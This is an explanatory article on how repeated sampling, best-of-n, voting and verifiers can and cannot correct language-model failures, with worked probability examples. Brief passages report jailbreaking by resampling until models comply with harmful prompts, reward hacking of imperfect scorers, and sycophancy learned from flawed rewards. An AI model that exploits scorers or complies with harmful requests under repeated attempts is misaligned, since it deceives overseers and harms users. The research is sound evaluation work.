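# Limits of inference-time search as a fix for undesirable model behaviour

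## How models are sampled, searched and trained

Inference-time search uses extra computation after training to get better answers from a language model. It doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. A developer may draw many answers to one question and keep the best, steer an answer while the model is writing it, or let the model reason at length before it answers. Developers use these methods to raise scores in mathematics and programming, and also to correct undesirable behaviour, such as false statements or compliance with dangerous requests. How well these methods can correct such behaviour depends on how the model produces answers.

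In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

If the model is guessing evenly across the calendar, asking it sixteen times will produce the right birthday about 4 percent of the time, and nothing in the list of answers will show which one is right. Someone with the birth certificate could identify it, but they wouldn't need to ask the model. Repeated sampling may still help the model reach a different good answer. The prompt allowed it to say "I don't know" (abstention), and sixteen conflicting dates suggest that it should.

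### From a policy to an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it reaches a stopping token or a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

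$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the answer tokens before it. The policy is this probability distribution over complete answers to a given prompt. Each attempt at the birthday question is a sample from this distribution, so repeated attempts can give different answers.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The software divides every logit by the temperature, $\tau$, before converting logits to probabilities. Suppose the three candidates for the next token have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 0.5$, the most likely token rises to 78 percent and the least likely drops to 2. At $\tau = 2$, the three probabilities become roughly 47, 33 and 19 percent. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy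 decoding. Sixteen attempts then yield the same answer, so drawing several answers is only worthwhile at a temperature above zero.

Many systems also exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling, for instance, allows only the k most probable tokens at each step (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*). An answer that needs an excluded token then has zero probability, no matter how many samples the system draws.

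### The search methods

The simplest way to use many draws is a majority vote, also known as self-consistency. The system samples n answers, extracts the final result from each and returns the most frequent one. This needs no outside judge, but it does need results that a program can compare, such as numbers or dates. It is poorly suited to essays because two essays rarely match. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that voting can also fail when the majority converges on a wrong answer.

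Best-of-n chooses an answer by score instead of by count. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as drawing answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ independently from the policy, obtaining a score $\hat{r}(x, y_i)$ for each, and returning the answer with the highest score.

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i \le n} \hat{r}(x, y_i)$$

The hat on $\hat{r}$ distinguishes the score the system can compute from the true quality $r^*$, which it can't observe. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related techniques. A weighted vote combines counting and scoring by adding up the scores of all the samples that reach the same final result.

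Guided decoding steers a model while it is still generating an answer. Welleck and colleagues describe one version, reward-augmented decoding. At each step, it scores the text that would result from adding each of the k most probable next tokens. It then adds a multiple of each score to that token's logit and samples from the adjusted distribution.

Tree search works on larger pieces of an answer. From a partial solution, the model proposes several next steps, a verifier scores them, and the system continues from the promising ones and drops the rest. It can also return to an earlier branch when the current one looks bad. Beam search is a simpler, related method that keeps a fixed number of partial answers at each step. Unlike best-of-n, guided decoding and verifier-led tree search both need a way to score unfinished answers.

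Longer reasoning puts the extra computation into a single attempt. The model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives its answer. Researchers call this sequential scaling, while generating many separate answers is parallel scaling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates longer reasoning with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then gave a justification to fit. A reasoning system compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and chose the coffee bean. The model compares candidates within the text it writes, so it doesn't need an external score.

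### Exact checkers, reward models and self-judgement

A verifier is anything that judges an answer, and verifiers vary greatly in reliability. In Welleck and colleagues' notation, a reward function stands in for what the user would find acceptable, and a scoring function stands in for the reward. Either function can miss part of what it stands in for.

The most reliable verifiers are exact checkers. A proof checker such as Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a mathematical argument, accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement. Code is usually checked with unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Unit tests are less exact, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought to include. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) therefore lists them among the imperfect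 verifiers. Many questions have no checker at all; for example, a program can't confirm Kalai's birthday without access to a record of it.

Developers often train a checker when no exact one exists. This reward model is usually a language model that outputs a number instead of text. It may be trained on pairs of answers with a person's choice between them, or on solutions labelled right or wrong. In the second case, the number estimates the probability that a solution is correct. An outcome reward model scores finished answers, while a process reward model scores individual steps and can therefore act as the process verifier that tree search needs. Both kinds accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and selecting strongly for a flawed score can raise the score while true quality falls (over-optimisation).

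The easiest option is to use an existing model as the verifier. *STEC* (2026), a paper on searching for evidence to answer complex questions, distinguishes verifiers that need their own training from training-free methods, which reuse an existing model as the judge, sometimes the same one that wrote the answers. Self-judgement can work when checking an answer is easier than producing one, as when a model substitutes a proposed solution back into an equation. It helps much less in the birthday example, because a model with no record of the date has no basis for grading sixteen guesses at it. Asking the judge repeatedly doesn't reliably fix this. An answer that fools a judge once tends to fool it again, as Iyengar observes, and tends to fool other judges too. Iyengar also counts the majority vote as a verifier, one that treats agreement among samples as evidence of correctness.

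### What training changes

Training shapes the policy that search draws from. The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but continues text instead of answering questions. In an example from Lambert, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governorship of Florida, an executive order and amendments to a treaty on plant breeding. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, named Bush, gave the dates of both terms and stopped.

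That further training, or post-training, usually has several parts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts with good responses, and it learns to imitate them. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on the comparisons and then adjusts the language model to score well on it. RLHF shares a weakness with best-of-n. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that the judge is itself a model and that flattery or padding can fool it.

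Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned judge with an automatic check. The model attempts each question several times, a program marks the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the answers that passed more likely. This cycle repeats, often with the same questions. If the program tests a stand-in for the goal, training will push the model towards the stand-in.

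The difference between training and search is clearest when comparing rejection sampling, a training method, with best-of-n. Both start by drawing many answers, scoring them and keeping the best. In rejection sampling, the developer then fine-tunes the model on the answers kept, which changes the model's policy and therefore its later first attempts, including those at other prompts. Best-of-n gives the top answer to the user without changing the model, so the same search must be run again when the next person enters the same prompt.

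Reasoning models combine training with extra computation at inference. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which Lambert names as the first successful deployments of RLVR-style training, learned in training to write long chains of thought, and they write them at inference with their weights fixed. Comparing a reasoning model with an older model that lacks such training therefore mixes the effect of the training with the effect of longer reasoning. Varying how much the same model reasons keeps the weights constant, and some models allow this through a low, medium or high effort setting.

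### Counting attempts

Papers in this field often report pass@1 and pass@k. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy with a single sampled answer per question.

Estimating pass@k takes some care. The usual method draws a larger number of samples, N, for each question and counts the correct ones, $C_i$ for question $i$. With $Q$ questions in all, the estimate is

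$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{Q} \sum_{i=1}^{Q} \left( 1 - \frac{\binom{N - C_i}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}} \right)$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn without replacement from the N are all wrong. If 5 of 20 samples are correct, the formula gives a pass@4 of 72 percent for that question. Using the observed accuracy of 25 percent to compute $1 - 0.75^4$ gives 68 percent. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this shortcut consistently gives too low an estimate, and the formula above has since become standard.

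Temperature also affects pass@k. *MultiPL-E* (2022), a set of programming tests in many languages, measured pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2, and pass@10 and pass@100 at 0.8. A single attempt does best when it stays close to the model's most likely answer, but extra attempts help only if they differ from one another. A pass@k figure therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

It's also easy to read too much into a high pass@k. The measure counts a problem as solved if any of the k sampled answers is correct. Because a user receives only one answer, this amounts to assuming a perfect verifier that can pick out a correct one.

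### Reachable, recognisable, affordable

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, trace the value of repeated sampling to two properties. One is coverage, the chance that at least one of the samples is acceptable. The other, which they call precision, is the ability to identify the acceptable ones. Iyengar puts the same idea as a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{a correct candidate exists}) \times P(\text{it is selected} \mid \text{it exists})$$

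Search can correct a failure when the policy can produce an acceptable answer, something can recognise that answer, and finding it fits within the available compute and time. If the chance of producing an acceptable answer or the chance of recognising one is close to zero, the other can't make up for it. Both chances also depend on the compute and time available. Best-of-n generates and judges n answers, so its compute grows in proportion to n, although the answers can be generated in parallel. Longer reasoning has to run in order, so the user waits longer.

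These conditions help clarify what it means for a failure to be "built into the policy", a phrase people often use loosely. It may mean that the good answer is missing. For example, a model that never learned a person's birthday produces the right date only as one guess among hundreds. The probability of the right answer is seldom zero, and Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually produce everything, given unlimited samples. But an answer that turns up by luck, with nothing to distinguish it from the wrong guesses, is missing for practical purposes.

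The phrase may instead mean that the good answer is too rare. For example, the model can produce a valid proof, but only once in many thousands of attempts. Whether that counts as a failure of the policy depends on how much compute each attempt takes and whether a proof checker is available to find the valid one.

A model may also produce a bad answer consistently. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. The correct count is 1. This is a systematic error, meaning one that repeats across samples, unlike the scattered birthdays. Agreement among the samples would make the answer more convincing but no less wrong. A consistent error doesn't by itself prevent search from finding a good answer. If 95 of 100 samples give a bad answer, an exact checker can still find a good one among the other five, while a majority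 vote will return the bad one.

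## What repeated sampling can and cannot reach

Simple arithmetic separates an answer that is rare from one that is missing for practical purposes. Let $p$ be the chance that a single sampled answer is acceptable. One sample fails with probability $1 - p$. Repeated samples are independent draws from the same policy, so all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1 - p)^n$. Coverage is the remaining probability:

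$$\text{coverage}(n) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For a 95 percent chance of getting at least one acceptable answer (95 percent coverage), the number of samples $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the chance that a single answer is acceptable. This is close to $3/p$ when $p$ is small. It takes 29 samples if one answer in ten is acceptable, and 299 if one in a hundred is. At one in a million, it takes about 3 million samples, which would cost about 3,000 dollars for one question even at a tenth of a cent per answer.

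A run of failures does not prove that a model can never succeed. If a model fails 1,000 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.3 percent, because by the same formula a model with that chance would produce such a run about one time in twenty.

### Voting and checking on three questions

How much of this coverage turns into correct answers for the user depends on how an answer is selected from the samples and how the wrong answers are distributed.

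Suppose a model answers three questions. On A and B, it gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time. Its wrong answers on A are split evenly among ten alternatives, at 6 percent each, while on B it always gives the same wrong answer. On C, it gives the correct answer once in a million attempts and nearly always gives the same wrong one. The table shows how often each procedure returns the correct answer, with ties in the vote broken at random.

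| Question | One sample | Majority vote of 16 | Exact checker on 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: many scattered wrong answers | 40% | 93% | 99.97% |
| B: one dominant wrong answer | 40% | 21% | 99.97% |
| C: correct answer almost never produced | 0.0001% | almost 0% | 0.0016% |

On question A, a hundred samples would contain about 40 correct answers and about six copies of each wrong one, so the vote converges on the correct answer. On B it converges on the wrong answer, so voting does worse than a single sample and gets worse as samples are added. With 100 samples, the vote is right about 2 percent of the time. The checker does equally well on A and B because it needs only one correct answer among the sixteen samples, and all sixteen are wrong with probability $0.6^{16}$, or 0.03 percent. On C the samples almost never include a correct answer for the checker to find.

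A systematic error therefore defeats voting, but it defeats verification only when it crowds out the right answer almost completely.

Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, to each of 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. They also tried to select the correct answers without an answer key, by majority vote, by reward model and by a combination of the two. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. On many problems, 1 percent of the samples or fewer were correct. A majority vote can't select answers that rare, and the reward model seldom identified them.

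Their experiments also included a case close to question C. Pythia, an older family of open models, produced no passing programs for the competitive programming problems in CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts at each, so an exact checker had nothing to select. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

### Does "bias" mean a fault in the policy?

Statisticians have a standard way to separate consistent errors from scattered ones, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied it to language models. They put the same question to a model many times and split its average error into two parts:

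$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

One of their versions uses the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth. Let $f$ be the probabilities that the model gives the answer options on one attempt, $\bar{f}$ their average over many attempts, and $y$ a list with 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - f \rVert^2 = \lVert y - \bar{f} \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar{f} - f \rVert^2$$

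The first term on the right is the squared bias, the squared distance between the model's average answer and the truth. The second is the variance, the spread of individual attempts around that average. Error-incoherence, the paper's term for variance's share of the total error, is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors vary but average out to zero. The paper's main results use a related formula with logarithms, and the Brier version gives the same qualitative pattern.

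Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters, all released in 2025. The tests covered graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), 500 real software issues (SWE-bench Verified) and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as a model's willingness to accept changes to its goals. The researchers took at least 30 samples per question. Some answers were extremely unstable. On one question about being disconnected, chosen because its variance was among the highest in the set, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt.

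Across these tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues tested whether difficulty explained this, since models reason longer about hard questions and get more of them wrong. They split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. Errors in the longer half were much more scattered, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. Splitting the software tasks by number of actions gave a similar result.

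Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more scattered on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. A larger reasoning budget raised accuracy and slightly reduced variance's share of the error for every frontier model except Sonnet 4.

The ensembling test is the most relevant to repeated sampling. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so a group of 32 had about 3 percent of the variance of a single attempt, but bias didn't change. They note that ensembling is often impractical for a model acting in the world, because nobody can reset the world between attempts.

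Questions A and B partly support the view that bias is the fault built into the policy and variance is the part that more samples can fix. If each sample names a single answer, the Brier formula gives A a squared bias of 0.40 and a variance of 0.80, and gives B 0.72 and 0.48. Hägele and colleagues also describe a version for right-or-wrong scoring, in which bias is 0 if the model's most likely answer is correct, which is exactly when a large vote succeeds, and 1 otherwise.

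But B and C both have a bias of 1 in that version, even though an exact checker fixes B and doesn't help C. Bias measures where most of the probability lies, not whether the correct answer has 40 percent of the remainder or one part in a million.

High variance can overstate how much averaging samples will help. A model that guesses Adam Kalai's birthday uniformly at random from 365 dates has a squared Brier bias of 0.997 and a variance of 0.997, so half of its error counts as variance. Averaging enough samples removes that half, but the result is an even spread across all 365 dates, which fairly represents the model's ignorance and doesn't identify his birthday.

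For GPQA and MMLU, the measured variance also includes differences between prompts, because the 30 attempts were three samples from each of ten prompts with different worked examples. If a model always answered correctly with one set of examples and always incorrectly with another, the measurement would show variance, but no number of samples from the second prompt would produce the right answer. A policy is defined for a given prompt, so this is a systematic error that changing the prompt can correct.

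For trained-in tendencies, Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. If training rewards flattery, for example, a model can flatter consistently because it has learned its objective well. Hägele and colleagues believe the second gap was not meaningful in their tasks, but they expect it to account for most of the error in capable models when developers specify the objective badly. Their finding that errors on hard tasks are often scattered therefore shouldn't be applied to sycophancy or cheating.

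### Why average coverage rises slowly

On any one question, coverage rises quickly with more samples. If $p$ is 10 percent, 44 samples give 99 percent coverage and 88 give 99.99 percent. Average coverage over a set of questions can rise more gradually. For several models in the 2024 experiments by Brown and colleagues, each tenfold increase in samples added a roughly constant number of percentage points. Going from one sample to 10,000 raised coverage from 0.02 to 7.1 percent for Gemma-2B on CodeContests, and from 0.27 to 57 percent for Pythia-160M on MATH. Both are small models. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43 percent.

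The average success rate rises slowly with more samples because some questions are much harder than others. A model might solve one question once in ten attempts, a second once in a hundred, and so on down to a fifth that it solves once in 100,000. Ten samples give a 65 percent chance of solving the first question and little chance of solving the rest. A hundred samples make the first nearly certain and give a 63 percent chance on the second. Each tenfold increase brings roughly one more question within reach, even though the chance that every sample fails on a given question falls exponentially with the number of samples.

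Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked this out in general. If $f(p)$ describes how success rates are distributed across the questions, the average failure rate after $k$ attempts is

$$1 - \text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 (1 - p)^k f(p)\, dp$$

If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the integral equals $1/(k + 1)$. Ten times as many samples then reduce the average failure rate about tenfold. A larger share of very hard questions slows the decline further. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law, falling in proportion to $k^{-b}$ for large $k$, if the density of questions near $p = 0$ behaves like $p^{b-1}$. Under mild conditions the converse holds too. With $b = 0.3$, it takes ten times as many samples to halve the failure rate. (Their theorem is about the negative logarithm of the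 average success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate once coverage is high.)

They checked the explanation against Pythia's answers to 128 MATH problems and against repeated attempts to make several commercial and open models comply with 159 harmful prompts. In both cases, success on individual items improved exponentially. The average followed a power law for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct, which complied with every harmful prompt within the available number of attempts. It had no tail of very resistant prompts, so its average rose faster than a power law.

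A developer can use single-attempt success rates to forecast the benefit of more samples. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to these rates and used it to calculate the curve of success against number of samples. In tests on synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent $b$ with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting the curve directly. The forecast still depends on an assumption about questions with no observed successes. If some of them have a success rate of exactly zero, the curve levels off below 100 percent, and a limited number of samples can't distinguish those questions from very hard ones.

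### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Best-of-n changes the distribution of a model's answers. This change is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under best-of-n and its probability under the original model. The average is taken over the answers that best-of-n returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

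A common formula for this divergence comes from an idealised case in which there are very many possible answers and no two have the same score. Rank the answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An answer at rank $u$ wins if all the other $n - 1$ samples fall below it, so best-of-n makes it $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm gives

$$\log n - \frac{n - 1}{n}$$

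Researchers often treated $\log n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-$n$ policy and any base policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. The bound is about 5.9 nats at $n = 1{,}000$ and 12.8 at a million, so very large increases in computation move the policy only moderately further from the base policy.

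The actual divergence can be much lower than the bound. On question B, with sixteen samples and an exact checker, the bound is 1.84 nats and the actual divergence is 0.91. Nearly every returned answer is already correct, so further samples would change almost nothing. If a model always gives the same answer, the divergence is zero for every $n$.

Best-of-n can return an answer only if it appears among the samples, so an individual answer becomes at most $n$ times as likely as it is in a single sample. With 1,000 samples, a one-in-a-million answer has at most a 0.1 percent chance of reaching the user, even if the scorer ranks it above everything else.

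Beirami and colleagues also showed that the win rate, the chance that best-of-n beats a single ordinary answer according to the score, is at most $n/(n + 1)$. This follows from symmetry, because when there are no ties, the answer set aside for comparison has a $1/(n + 1)$ chance of being the best of $n + 1$ independent draws. At $n = 16$ the limit is 94 percent. They conclude that fewer than 1,000 samples can give a very good balance between win rate and divergence. Both measures take the score as given, so they don't show whether a higher score means a better answer.

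*The Coverage Principle* (2025) relates the number of samples to the quality of the result when the score is exact. The bound depends on the share of an ideal policy's answers that the model is at least $M$ times less likely to produce. If that share is at most half, $2M \log(1/\varepsilon)$ samples bring the average score of best-of-n to within that share plus $\varepsilon$ of the ideal policy's score. For $M = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 9,200 samples. A companion result shows that best-of-n requires this kind of coverage of the ideal policy's answers.

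### Why pass@k rewards guessing

On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing has a pass@1 of 25 percent and a pass@16 of 99 percent. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a pass@1000 of 63 percent. Mathematical benchmarks often check only the final answer, so a high pass@k can include answers the model reached by luck or faulty reasoning. A proof checker avoids this problem because it checks the argument itself.

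With enough attempts, a model can match a wrong answer key by luck. Brown and colleagues found one problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, whose official answer was wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, so it scored zero on the problem. The smaller 8B model gave it at least three times, and the benchmark counted each mistake as a success.

Guessing contributes more to pass@$k$ as $k$ grows. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. It shows that pass@$k$ is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, and that a larger $k$ puts more weight on low thresholds. At $k = 1{,}000$, about 63 percent of the weight is on thresholds below one success in a thousand attempts. As $k$ increases without limit, pass@$k$ approaches the share of questions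 that the model has any chance of answering correctly.

Repeated sampling can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model solves every question 1 percent of the time, while another solves half the questions every time and the other half never. With one attempt per question, the first scores 1 percent and the second 50 percent. With 1,000 attempts, if one correct attempt is enough, the first scores almost 100 percent and the second still scores 50. The first model can solve more questions, but someone without a good way to check answers would be better off with the second.

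Another response is to count a correct answer only if its reasoning is also correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), which mainly studies what training adds to a base model, calls this measure CoT-Pass@K. The measure uses the standard pass@k formula but replaces the number of correct answers with the number that also have a correct chain of thought. If 10 of 100 samples have the right answer and only 2 of those have correct reasoning, pass@16 is 84 percent and CoT-Pass@16 is 30 percent.

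In practice, however, another language model usually judges the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that these judges mainly responded to whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer. They didn't reliably detect the faulty steps in the tests, and the metric's own judge also approved most wrong answers. The average gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k shrank from 19.7 to 4.1 points across two generations of models. The paper attributes this to the judges rather than to a decline in guessing, because the two measures must converge if the judges approve nearly everything and most answers are right.

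Human grading gives some reassurance that correct answers in the older results came from valid reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought behind GSM8K answers marked correct and judged more than 90 percent of them valid. Even on problems that the model solved in at most 10 percent of attempts, 11 of the 15 chains were valid, and three of the other four came from one problem whose answer key was wrong. The sample is small and covers only easy mathematics, and the finding doesn't carry over to multiple-choice tests, where a guess is much more likely to be correct.

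### Raising the odds through the prompt

When good answers are too rare, a developer can try to raise $p$ before drawing more samples. Raising it from one in a million to one in a thousand cuts the number of samples needed for 95 percent coverage from 3 million to about 3,000. Changing the prompt can sometimes achieve this without any training.

Repeated sampling also works better when the samples vary. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) says that extra samples improve accuracy only if the candidates are diverse enough. Brown and colleagues used only temperature to vary their samples. They point to AlphaCode, DeepMind's earlier system for competitive programming, which varied the descriptive tags in its prompts from sample to sample.

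*Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) starts from the limit illustrated by question C, that no selection method can help if the model gives good answers negligible probability. The system retrieves earlier, highly scored answers that are relevant to the new question. The model rewrites them in the format and style of the task, and the system adds them to the prompt as examples. The system then runs ordinary best-of-n on the new prompt, sampling $N$ answers and using a reward model to choose among them.

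Lei and colleagues also analyse mathematically how such examples shift the model's output towards high-scoring answers. In their experiments on mathematics and safety, the method outperformed ordinary sampling with the same number of answers and needed fewer answers to reach a given level of performance. It scored 88.7 percent on GSM8K and 54.4 percent on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, though such scores depend on the underlying model and $N$ as well as the examples.

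The method needs a stock of good answers to similar questions, so it suits some failures better than others. An example can demonstrate a technique that the model knows but rarely uses, or a safe way to handle a dangerous request. But examples that correctly state other people's birthdays would not make the model more likely to state Kalai's correctly.

A model can also supply its own examples. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, study a procedure that generates answers in sequence and adds only the high-scoring ones to the prompt for later attempts. They treat the language model as a mixture of policies, some better than others, and prove that ordinary best-of-n is suboptimal in that setting. Best-of-n keeps drawing from the same mixture, whereas good answers in the prompt shift later attempts towards the better policies. The procedure needs at least one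 good answer to begin with and a scorer that rates it highly. If the scorer gives a bad answer a higher score, that answer goes into the prompt instead.

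## How an imperfect scorer limits best-of-n

Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest score, which may be high because the answer is good or because the scorer overrated it. Extra samples give the search more chances to find both good answers and overrated ones.

### The winner's curse

Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bid wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is usually too high, so the winner overpays. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies this idea to best-of-n.

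Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds an independent random error with the same distribution. The top-scoring answer out of 16 has an average score of 2.5 but an average true quality of only 1.25. With 1,000 answers, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, true quality rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the score. With errors of this kind, searching over more answers widens the gap between score and true quality, but it still improves quality on average.

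Extra samples do harm when the scorer is wrong about the very answers that it scores highest. Suppose instead that true quality rises evenly with the score, from 0 for the lowest-scoring answers to 0.95 at the 95th percentile, but that the top 5 percent are worthless answers that merely look good. The average quality of the answer that best-of-n returns is then

$$\frac{n}{n+1} \times 0.95^{\,n+1}$$

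A single answer has an average quality of 0.45. Best-of-4 raises the average to 0.62, but best-of-16 lowers it to 0.39 and best-of-50 to 0.07. The coverage formula also applies to bad answers, so fifty samples have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of the worthless answers, and best-of-n returns a worthless answer whenever the samples include one.

Over-optimisation of this kind is a realistic concern because reward models learn mainly from typical answers. A large pool also contains unusual answers, and Huang and colleagues point out that reward models make more errors when scoring these.

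### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" instead of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences, then selected answers with the small models and graded those answers with the large one.

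The gold-standard score first rose and then fell as n increased. The curve fitted a simple formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in the gold-standard score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast scoring errors reduce the gain. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula for $R$ using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. They used n to calculate the divergence, with the formula that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be only an upper bound, so $d$ is best read as another way to express n.

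Larger reward models and more training data improved the results. A larger policy gained less from selection because its ordinary answers were already better, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues noted that normally distributed noise alone can't explain the fall in quality after the peak, so the reward models must have erred in some other way on the highest-scoring answers.

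They found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their theory starts from the fact that $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers can involve at most $2M$ different answers. At best, then, a selection rule can find the best of those. The highest of $m$ draws from a bell curve grows only as $\sqrt{2 \log m}$, which leads to the limit

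$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ the allowed KL divergence and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, selecting harder doesn't raise the limit any further, and it risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as the scorers. They trained the scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192. The peak gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of training comparisons. This function grows so slowly that doubling it from its value at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

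For the smallest scorer, a curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost as well, while curves based on $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Both studies used a reward model in place of human judgement, and Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human preferences to future work.

### A bound with two opposing terms

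Huang and colleagues analyse the trade-off mathematically. They measure a reward model by its mean squared error, which compares its score $\hat{r}$ with the true reward $r^*$ on the policy's ordinary answers:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(\hat{r}(x, y) - r^*(x, y)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that generates the samples. They compare the result of search with a better policy $\pi^*$, and measure how far apart the two policies are with the coverage coefficient:

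$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $p$, and $\pi^*$ gives the same correct answers in the same proportions but never a wrong one. Every correct answer is then $1/p$ times as likely under $\pi^*$ as under the model, so $C = 1/p$. A model that is right one time in ten has a coefficient of 10. Despite the name, a higher coefficient means the model covers the good answers less well.

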